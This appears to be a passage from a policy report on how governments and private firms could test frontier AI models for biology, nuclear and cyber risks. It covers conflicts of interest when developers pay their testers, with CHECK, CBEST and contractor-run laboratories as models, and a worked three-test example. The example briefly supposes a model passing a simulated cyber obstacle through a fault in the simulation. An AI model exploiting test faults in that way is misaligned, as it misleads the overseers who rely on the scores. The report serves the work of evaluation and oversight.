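A private assurer may worry about losing the next contract if the developer pays for the test. It could please the developer without lying, by testing a safeguard with slightly easier questions, stopping a capability test early or describing a borderline result generously.

A developer that bought two tests a year at £550,000 each would pay the 30-person London firm £5.5 million over five years, as much as the firm's annual budget. METR avoids much of this financial pressure by relying on donations, but it still needs developers to give it access. AISI's access is voluntary too, so it may also be tempted to soften a criticism.

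The best remedy for the payment problem is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this idea on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report readings just inside the legal limit. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economists had some audited by randomly assigned firms, which received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random rechecks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

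AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Five companies contributing £1.1 million each would cover the London firm's budget, and an independent body could assign testers to models. That body would have to match testers to subjects, since a cyber specialist would be little use on a virology test, and few firms can do either kind of test well. Rechecking results would also be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could take another reading from the same chimney. Someone rechecking an AI test would have to repeat part of it with the same model and, for a secret test, the same clearance.

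If developers keep paying directly, a contract can at least fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the result. The assurer could also publish the share of its income that comes from each developer, and cap that share. A 20% cap would be hard to meet with so few customers, but readers could still see from the published shares how much income the assurer would lose if a developer left.

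Longer contracts would make the assurer less dependent on the developer renewing its access. A three-year agreement could cover every frontier model the developer releases and require it to give written reasons for ending the arrangement early. If the assurer could publish those reasons, the developer would face some consequences for dismissing a critic. The developer could change assurers at the end of the term to keep the two from becoming too close, though a new team would need time to learn how to get the models to perform at their best.

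Publication terms matter just as much, because an honest finding can't help a customer who never sees it. A sensible contract might give the developer 14 days to request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, but no say over the conclusions. The assurer should be able to tell readers when a redaction affects those conclusions, a right that Apollo Research has obtained from OpenAI. The assurer could also send the unredacted report to AISI and warn the government immediately about an urgent danger. Developers may resist these terms, but an insurer could give less weight to any report produced without them.

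Customers would be safest with both a government test and a private one, because ministers and developers often want to hide different things. Having both would protect customers less if the government toned down its findings to please the same developers, as CAISI's critics fear.

### What a state can do with a finding

A private assurer that finds a serious danger can tell the developer, its customers and, if its contract allows, the public. A government can do more, whether its own staff or a private firm found the danger.

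A government can warn the people who run critical systems, as the NCSC did after Zero Energy. A private firm could publish the same advice, but it would not know which hospitals used the vulnerable software, and the hospitals might not take an unfamiliar company seriously. American officials can go beyond advice in some cases. Executive Order 14409 instructed the Department of Homeland Security to issue directives through CISA to protect civilian government systems. These directives bind federal agencies but not private companies.

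Governments can also coordinate repairs. Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order created, began on 14 July. A White House official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that the aim was to avoid duplicate reports, confirm that the flaws were real, and have engineers from industry and government fix the most important ones first. As an example of duplication, suppose five companies use AI to search the same open-source program, and each reports 200 flaws. If all five find the same 150 and each finds 50 that the others miss, the program's volunteers receive 1,000 reports about only 400 flaws.

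Companies and researchers submit reports to Gold Eagle, which screens them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then go to the agency's existing disclosure platform, where staff coordinate the response, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform, according to The Record. The government therefore did not need to supply all the technical skill. Its main contribution is bringing together banks, power companies, software projects and agencies that might not disclose their weaknesses to a private firm.

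Gold Eagle, the White House's AI-backed clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. The White House (2026) promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the initiative could help organisations decide what to fix first. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that holding so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically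 requested money for the clearinghouse in the next financial year.

A government can also alert its allies. In 2023 the UK government planned to share AISI's results with other countries where developers would deploy the models, if it could do so safely. Intelligence agencies can also tell their foreign partners the secret reasons for a warning, which a private firm could not lawfully do without permission. But alliances are not always reliable. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI.

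The strongest responses to a test result are to restrict the model or change the law. Government testers have better access than private assurers to the people who can do this, but cannot make them act. When the US government used export controls against Anthropic to restrict a model, CAISI appears to have tested it only days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. AISI also lacks regulatory powers, though Transformer thinks it has more influence within its own government.

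Congress may change this after the Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Representative Lori Trahan is also reworking a bill to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress allowed officials to halt a release based on an independent test, only the government could give the order, but a private assurer could supply the evidence.

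## Ways for governments to lend their assets to private testers

Governments already share secrets, premises and legal authority with private testers in other fields. Britain has two schemes under which private companies attack important computer networks with official approval, and the United States pays contractors to run its nuclear weapons laboratories. AISI and NIST have begun to lend smaller assets to AI testers.

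### CHECK

British public bodies hire private companies to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses. Under the CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies that meet its standards for this work. The government turned to industry because demand for these tests was growing, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Find the answers, start the journey*. CHECK tests are mandatory for public-sector systems with classified data, and any other organisation can buy them too (Cradduck, 2025, *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*).

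The NCSC supplies its approval, a testing method and some training. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have at least SC clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Companies must also have training plans for their testers, and these plans may include NCSC masterclasses. GCHQ sponsors some of the clearances, according to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). Similar sponsorship would help an AI assurer that had no sponsor for its staff.

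The customer pays the company, agrees with it on what to test and decides what to repair. If the customer asks for a test that won't reveal much, the company has to explain why and suggest another. If the customer insists, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The NCSC receives reports on systems below SECRET, checks a sample of them for quality and looks for weaknesses that many organisations share. Customers keep the reports on more sensitive systems but must show them to the NCSC on request.

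The NCSC tells buyers not to treat CHECK membership as a guarantee that a company poses no security risk. It has not assessed any company's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems, and advises buyers to check such claims themselves. Frontier models are at least as specialised, so CHECK membership would be decent evidence that a firm's staff had clearance and could attack an ordinary network, but poor evidence that they could elicit a new model's full capabilities.

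### CBEST

The Bank of England's CBEST scheme gives the state more control. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority choose which banks to test, and each bank then hires two accredited companies, one to provide the threat intelligence and one to carry out the attack. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, so that the bank's defenders react as they would to a real intruder. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out these roles.

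The regulator proposes which of the bank's services to test, comments on the threat intelligence before it is final, and supervises the repairs. It supplies a smaller amount of secret intelligence than the scheme's reputation might suggest. The private intelligence company relies on evidence about real attackers and on public information about the bank. The NCSC's free warning service includes feeds that are unavailable elsewhere, and the regulator checks that the bank has signed up, but the service is for the bank's defenders rather than the testers.

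CBEST also has useful rules about conflicts of interest. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires a tester to tell the regulator if it suspects that the bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its defenders or pressed for a good result. The guide also requires the bank to report a tester to CREST, the industry body that handles accreditation, if the tester manipulates the process.

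The main drawback is that the average project takes nine to 12 months, including the time needed to choose and hire the two companies. Even so, the testers have less time than some real attackers, who may prepare for months and can break the law to learn about a bank's internal network. A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments", although 13 of them had identified 469 successful tactics, or about 36 each. The regulators maintained in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* that the scheme delivers "strong assurance".

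### Laboratories run by contractors

Most American nuclear weapons scientists work for private employers. The Department of Energy owns the land, buildings and equipment at the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), but contractors run them. A Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia, and a company formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California operates Los Alamos. The department sets the contractors' work, covers their costs and pays them a fee that depends partly on performance.

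This arrangement is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the UK government's 2023 claim, since private employees hold some of the most sensitive knowledge in the world. But they work on government property, with government secrets, on tasks the government chooses, so a laboratory scientist who helped CAISI test a model could not take the answer key to another client.

The government can lose track of what its contractor is doing. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed burst in an underground store in New Mexico. The Department of Energy cut the contractor's fee by about 90% and later put the contract out to competition. Britain instead brought its nuclear weapons work back under state control. The Ministry of Defence took over the Atomic Weapons Establishment from a consortium led by Lockheed Martin in 2021, so British nuclear weapons expertise is now mainly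 in a state-owned body.

Few assurers could run a weapons laboratory, but a government could apply the same principle on a smaller scale by owning a secure testing room and its computers and paying a firm to staff them.

### Federally funded research centres

The American government also pays universities and non-profits to run research centres under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. These are called federally funded research and development centres, and they include most of the Energy Department's laboratories.

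On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Department of Defense appoint some of these centres as assessors of frontier AI evaluation standards. They would stand between the developers and the agencies that decide which models meet the NSA's classified threshold. The federation named four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
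- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

The centres already have secure premises, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable.

Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and an agency decides whether to authorise it. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company normally pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest that the federation's plan would avoid.

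The plan deals better with pressure from developers than with pressure from government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors, and it sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. Analysts there might hesitate to tell their main customer that its benchmark contained a mistake. Analysts at an Energy Department laboratory, or at another centre with a different sponsor, would have less to lose by pointing it out.

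The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early under the June order. If those criteria covered organisations that test models, a private assurer could find out how to qualify.

### AISI's outside work and NIST's hidden data

AISI has used outside help at several stages of its testing. SpecterOps helped build its simulated networks, and Irregular ran its own private tasks in a joint study with AISI on token budgets. In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for software that lets a model act as an agent. It also funded Epoch AI, a research organisation, to ask AI researchers how to evaluate models' ability to automate AI research.

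When AISI commissions a test, it pays, sets the requirements and decides how to use the result. The outside firm can vouch only for the part it worked on. SpecterOps, for example, could explain how it designed a network, but would need AISI's records to confirm a model's score. A firm that competes for a bounty without seeing AISI's threat model may write a well-designed test of the wrong step.

AISI makes some of its assets freely available to anyone. It released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. In June 2026 it published more of the software behind its own research. Private assurers can use all of these without clearance or a contract, although public test questions may end up in training data.

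NIST has tried to solve that last problem. According to ExecutiveGov, in July 2026 it launched a testbed that evaluates models with "sequestered data", meaning data that NIST holds back from developers so they can't train on it. NIST has tested face-recognition software in a similar way for years. Developers hand over their software free of charge, and NIST runs it on photographs that it chooses and the developers have never seen. NIST then publishes the scores, and buyers decide how to use them.

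The data is harder to keep hidden when testing frontier models. NIST can run face-recognition software on its own computers, but a closed model is usually hosted by its developer, who would receive the questions. NIST would therefore need the developer to promise not to log them, as AISI wants developers to do.

Repeated testing can also mislead even if the questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and each has an even chance of answering any of 100 hidden questions correctly. The best version would typically score about 59 by luck. A developer that advertised only that score would make the model look better than it was. NIST could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing every score.

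A private assurer can also hold hidden data, as Scale AI does. A government's advantage is that it doesn't have to sell anything to the companies it tests.

### The Innovation Fund

Money is the easiest asset for a government to share. The UK provides it through the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which equals one-sixth of AISI's annual budget. The government planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the fund supports research, pilot projects and prototypes in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, alongside AISI's work on the security risks of advanced AI. Those sectors include life sciences and defence, so a new method for testing biological or cyber capabilities could plausibly qualify.

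The only project publicly tied to the fund is a Centre for AI Measurement, which BMTA's *AI measurement* announced. It is led by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's government-owned national measurement institute. AISI is also involved in this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Better measurement would help private assurers by making their results easier for customers to compare. But no award to a private tester of frontier models appears to have been announced.

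The fund pays people to invent testing methods, and DSIT decides which ones to support. A firm could win a grant, spend a year building an excellent virology test, and then find that no developer would let it try the test on an unreleased model. AISI could make the grants more useful by promising to try the best new tests on models it already has permission to test.

### What carries over to frontier models

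AISI could copy CHECK's practice of approving companies before anyone needs them. It could keep a register of firms whose key staff already had clearance and had passed a practical exercise, such as eliciting the abilities of a model when AISI already knew what it could do. In 2025 the government judged it too early to accredit AI assurers in general, because the market was immature and the firms' services varied widely. A register for one kind of test would be much easier to set up. AISI could also brief the registered firms regularly, as the NCSC does.

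Governments could follow CBEST and check a private firm's threat model without sharing the intelligence they use to check it. An official could read the firm's draft, strike out any unrealistic steps and approve the rest. CBEST's duty to report manipulation would also work well in AI testing. Developers would know that the assurer had to tell AISI if they tried to shorten a test or withhold the version of the model with reduced safeguards.

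The authority behind CBEST is harder to copy. Banks cooperate because the regulators supervise them, whereas AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Parliament would probably have to legislate before AISI could send an approved firm to a reluctant developer, and an audit law that covered only paperwork would not be enough.

The small number of developers is another difficulty. Suppose five companies each release three frontier models a year, and each model gets one full outside test. Ten approved firms would share 15 tests, too few for most of them to keep specialists employed or stay in practice. Two or three firms for each subject would be more realistic. AISI could then read every report instead of a sample, but it could not easily protect a developer's identity. If it announced that one developer in five had poor safeguards, people in the industry would soon guess which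 one, whereas the NCSC can report common weaknesses across hundreds of organisations without embarrassing any of them.

AI tests also go out of date quickly. The Bank of England's indicative schedule for the four phases of CBEST adds up to 34 weeks. On AISI's February estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time. The attack phase alone takes about 14 weeks, more than three times the longest period of early access under the June order. An AI version of CBEST would therefore need its contracts, threat model and tasks finished before testers received the AI model. The state would also need to replace tasks between models and check that the new tasks were as hard as the old ones, or nobody could compare the scores.

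Test results may be dangerous. A model's correct answer about a dangerous pathogen is still correct, and so still dangerous, after the developer strengthens the model's refusals, whereas an old CBEST report is much less useful to a thief once the bank has repaired the weakness. An uncleared assurer could also produce an answer that it had no right to keep, particularly on nuclear weapons. Its contract should therefore name an official to call, a secure place for the records and a point at which testers must stop.

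CBEST offers a precedent for when to stop. Its testers may reach a position from which they could do serious damage, but may not go further. The equivalent in a biology test would be to stop once the model had solved the last harmless proxy.

### One model, three tests

Suppose a developer has a new model that needs biology, nuclear and cyber tests before release. AISI coordinates and pays for the work. The uncleared assurer is the 30-person London firm. The cleared contractor is a security company whose staff have the right clearances and can work in government buildings. The biology test concerns novices, and the cyber test concerns a criminal gang.

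| Step | Biology | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the threat model | Assurer: biologists publish most methods | State: the hard steps are secret | State: the NCSC may know where real gangs get stuck |
| Design tasks | Assurer: it can hire experienced virologists | State: the questions could reveal the secrets | Contractor: it can turn secret findings into an unclassified network |
| Obtain the model | State: AISI has an agreement with the developer | State: the model must go on a classified network | State: the biology agreement covers this test too |
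| Elicit | Assurer: the prompts contain nothing secret | Contractor: the work needs both clearance and elicitation skill | Assurer: skill matters more than secrets |
| Grade | Assurer: its virologists can mark the answers | State: only weapons scientists have a reliable answer key | Assurer: the model either reaches the target file or fails |
| Interpret | Assurer: it can compare the score with experts and older models | State: the meaning depends on the secret threat model | State: the NCSC knows more about how weak British networks are |
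| Act | State: AISI can press for better safeguards and brief ministers | State: officials can give allies the secret reasons for a warning | State: the NCSC can warn organisations at risk |

The state does 12 of the 21 jobs, the assurer seven and the contractor two. The assurer's share would be larger if measured in hours, because writing biology tasks and eliciting a model's capabilities take longer than arranging access.

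A government biologist could spend a couple of days screening the biology tasks, and a Dstl chemist could do the same for a chemistry test. The assurer could still use the remaining tasks, but would have to disclose that an official had removed some.

The handover is riskier for the cyber test. The contractor may have placed an obstacle in the network because the NCSC knows that real gangs fail there, but the contractor can't tell the assurer why the obstacle matters. If the model gets round it through a fault in the simulation, the assurer may count this as a success. The contractor could reduce the risk by listing what the model must achieve at each stage, without giving the reasons, and by watching the first few attempts.

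Although the London firm has no part in testing the model's nuclear knowledge, it could write the software that puts the questions to the model and records the answers, much as Anthropic built a classifier from warning signs that the NNSA supplied. Officials would load the real questions on a computer that the firm could not access.

Suppose the model answers 61 of 100 biology tasks correctly, while virologists average 24 on the same tasks. In the cyber test it finishes the attack in four of ten attempts. AISI keeps the nuclear result secret. The firm could truthfully state that:

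- It tested a named, reduced-safeguard version of the model for 20 working days, and AISI paid a fixed fee whatever the result.
- The model scored 61 out of 100 on biology tasks that the firm had written and an official had screened, compared with an average of 24 for virologists.
- The model completed the simulated cyber-attack in four of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens and no human defenders.
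- A cleared contractor built the network, and the firm did not see the intelligence behind it.
- The firm did not assess the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

It could not show that the model was safe, or that a novice could use the model's biology answers in a laboratory. Nor could it show that the network resembled a real gang's targets, although AISI could add a signed statement that it did. The cyber result is also imprecise, because four successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

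AISI and the firm should agree on the sentence about nuclear weapons before the test and use it in every report, whatever the results. If AISI let the firm mention reassuring nuclear results but not worrying ones, readers would soon learn to assume the results were worrying whenever a report left them out.
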